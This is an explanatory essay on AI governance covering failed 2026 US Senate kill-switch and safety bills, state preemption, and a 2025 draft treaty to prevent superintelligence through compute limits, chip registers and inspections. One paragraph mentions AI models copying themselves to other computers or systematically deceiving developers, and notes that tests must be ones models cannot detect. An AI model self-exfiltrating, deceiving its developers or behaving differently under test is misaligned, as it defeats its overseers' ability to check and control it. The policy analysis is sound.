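On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would require a "kill switch" in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that fellow Republican Rand Paul objected to an open-ended mandate and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul suggested a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action further.

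Paul asked about the bill's scope. A compute threshold like California's would settle much of that question, because ordinary prescription software isn't trained with 10^26 operations. Paul called for discussion instead, and Kennedy made the usual criticism of such calls.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, would have made safety reviews mandatory, but a Republican objection blocked it on 29 September. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he intends to keep trying. A bipartisan group including Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz was working on a different bill. In Reuters' *I'm not a doomer*, Warner said that much of that bill concerned reports after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), also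 published on 29 September, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce the bipartisan bill before the election.

Six executives signed the White House accord the same day. A single objection stopped each of the Kennedy and Warner bills, so we can't tell from their failure how a majority would have voted. The bills still show that a proposal can specify a duty and fail at the first procedural step.

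A federal law would not necessarily strengthen state laws. California's legislators wrote that SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weaker act of Congress could replace a stronger state rule.

### Banning an outcome or its precursors

The same drafting problem is harder for countries writing a treaty, because no legislature or attorney general has authority over them. Many campaigners want a treaty to ban superintelligence, and the obvious wording would ban the outcome itself.

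A ban on superintelligence is hard to enforce in time. Nobody can be sure that a system is superintelligent until somebody has built it, and by then it may be too late to stop. A developer planning a training run can't tell whether the result will be legal, and one that wants to get as close to the limit as possible can always claim that its next model will fall just short of it. Supporters of a more exact ban therefore want to prohibit measurable steps that a developer must take before reaching superintelligence. They point to nuclear arms control, where officials work with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

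These figures are real, but not all of them come from bans. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the amounts of plutonium and uranium to plan its inspections, because a state might be able to make a bomb from that much material. The missile figure comes from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a better example of a ban on something countable. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991.

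Nuclear treaties also ban outcomes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon, so the ban covers designs that the drafters had not thought of, while inspectors measure the material that any design would need. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly prohibits toxic chemicals for any purpose it does not permit, and lists particular chemicals that states must declare. A treaty on superintelligence could also combine a general ban with a list of things for inspectors to count.

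It is difficult to choose what to measure. Some people suggest testing for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers without help or systematically deceiving its developers. These abilities are closer to the danger, but inspectors would need tests that models can't detect. Training compute is easier to measure, but nobody knows how many operations it would take to produce a superintelligence, whereas physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs.

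The answer would also change as researchers found more efficient methods. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years a developer would need only

1 ÷ 3^4 = 1/81

of the original amount. A limit that was safely low when states signed the treaty could soon be too high.

### A complete draft treaty

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and it relies mainly on limits on computing power:

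- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to refine an existing one.
- Developers may train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only under monitoring.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

The draft's main limit is one hundredth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the draft would ban training a model with even a tenth as many operations. People could still use existing models.

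The limit on clusters fits the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running constantly at full speed would reach the forbidden amount in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 62 million seconds,

or about two years. They would need only a week to reach 10^22, the level at which monitoring starts. A government that hid 1,600 chips and connected them could carry out a forbidden run in about a week, so inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips that exist.

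The draft would have states track chips from the factory onwards, find those already sold, and gather the chips in declared facilities. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, for example by measuring how much power a facility uses or repeating part of a computation to see whether the owner had described it honestly. States would also protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence services. These measures are very intrusive. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, so the rule would apply to many university departments and medium-sized companies.

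The draft agreement would also prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods could defeat a compute limit. This is the least exact part of the text. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a mathematician's new idea for training models with less compute is dangerous research. A technical body would have to decide which research is dangerous, and governments that didn't trust it could accuse each other of hiding research or of using the ban to hold back a rival's industry.

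One objection to the draft treaty is that no state is ready to sign it, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The American president has promised to encourage AI rather than restrict it, and China has given no sign that it would accept inspectors in its data centres. More precise wording wouldn't remove this objection, because the draft already specifies who must do what and how others would check.

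Governments could use parts of the draft before accepting the whole. A register of advanced chips would be useful even under a much weaker agreement, such as a cap on the size of data centres, and a country could start one for its own territory without waiting for a treaty. Delay makes the work harder, because every chip sold before the register begins will have to be found later.
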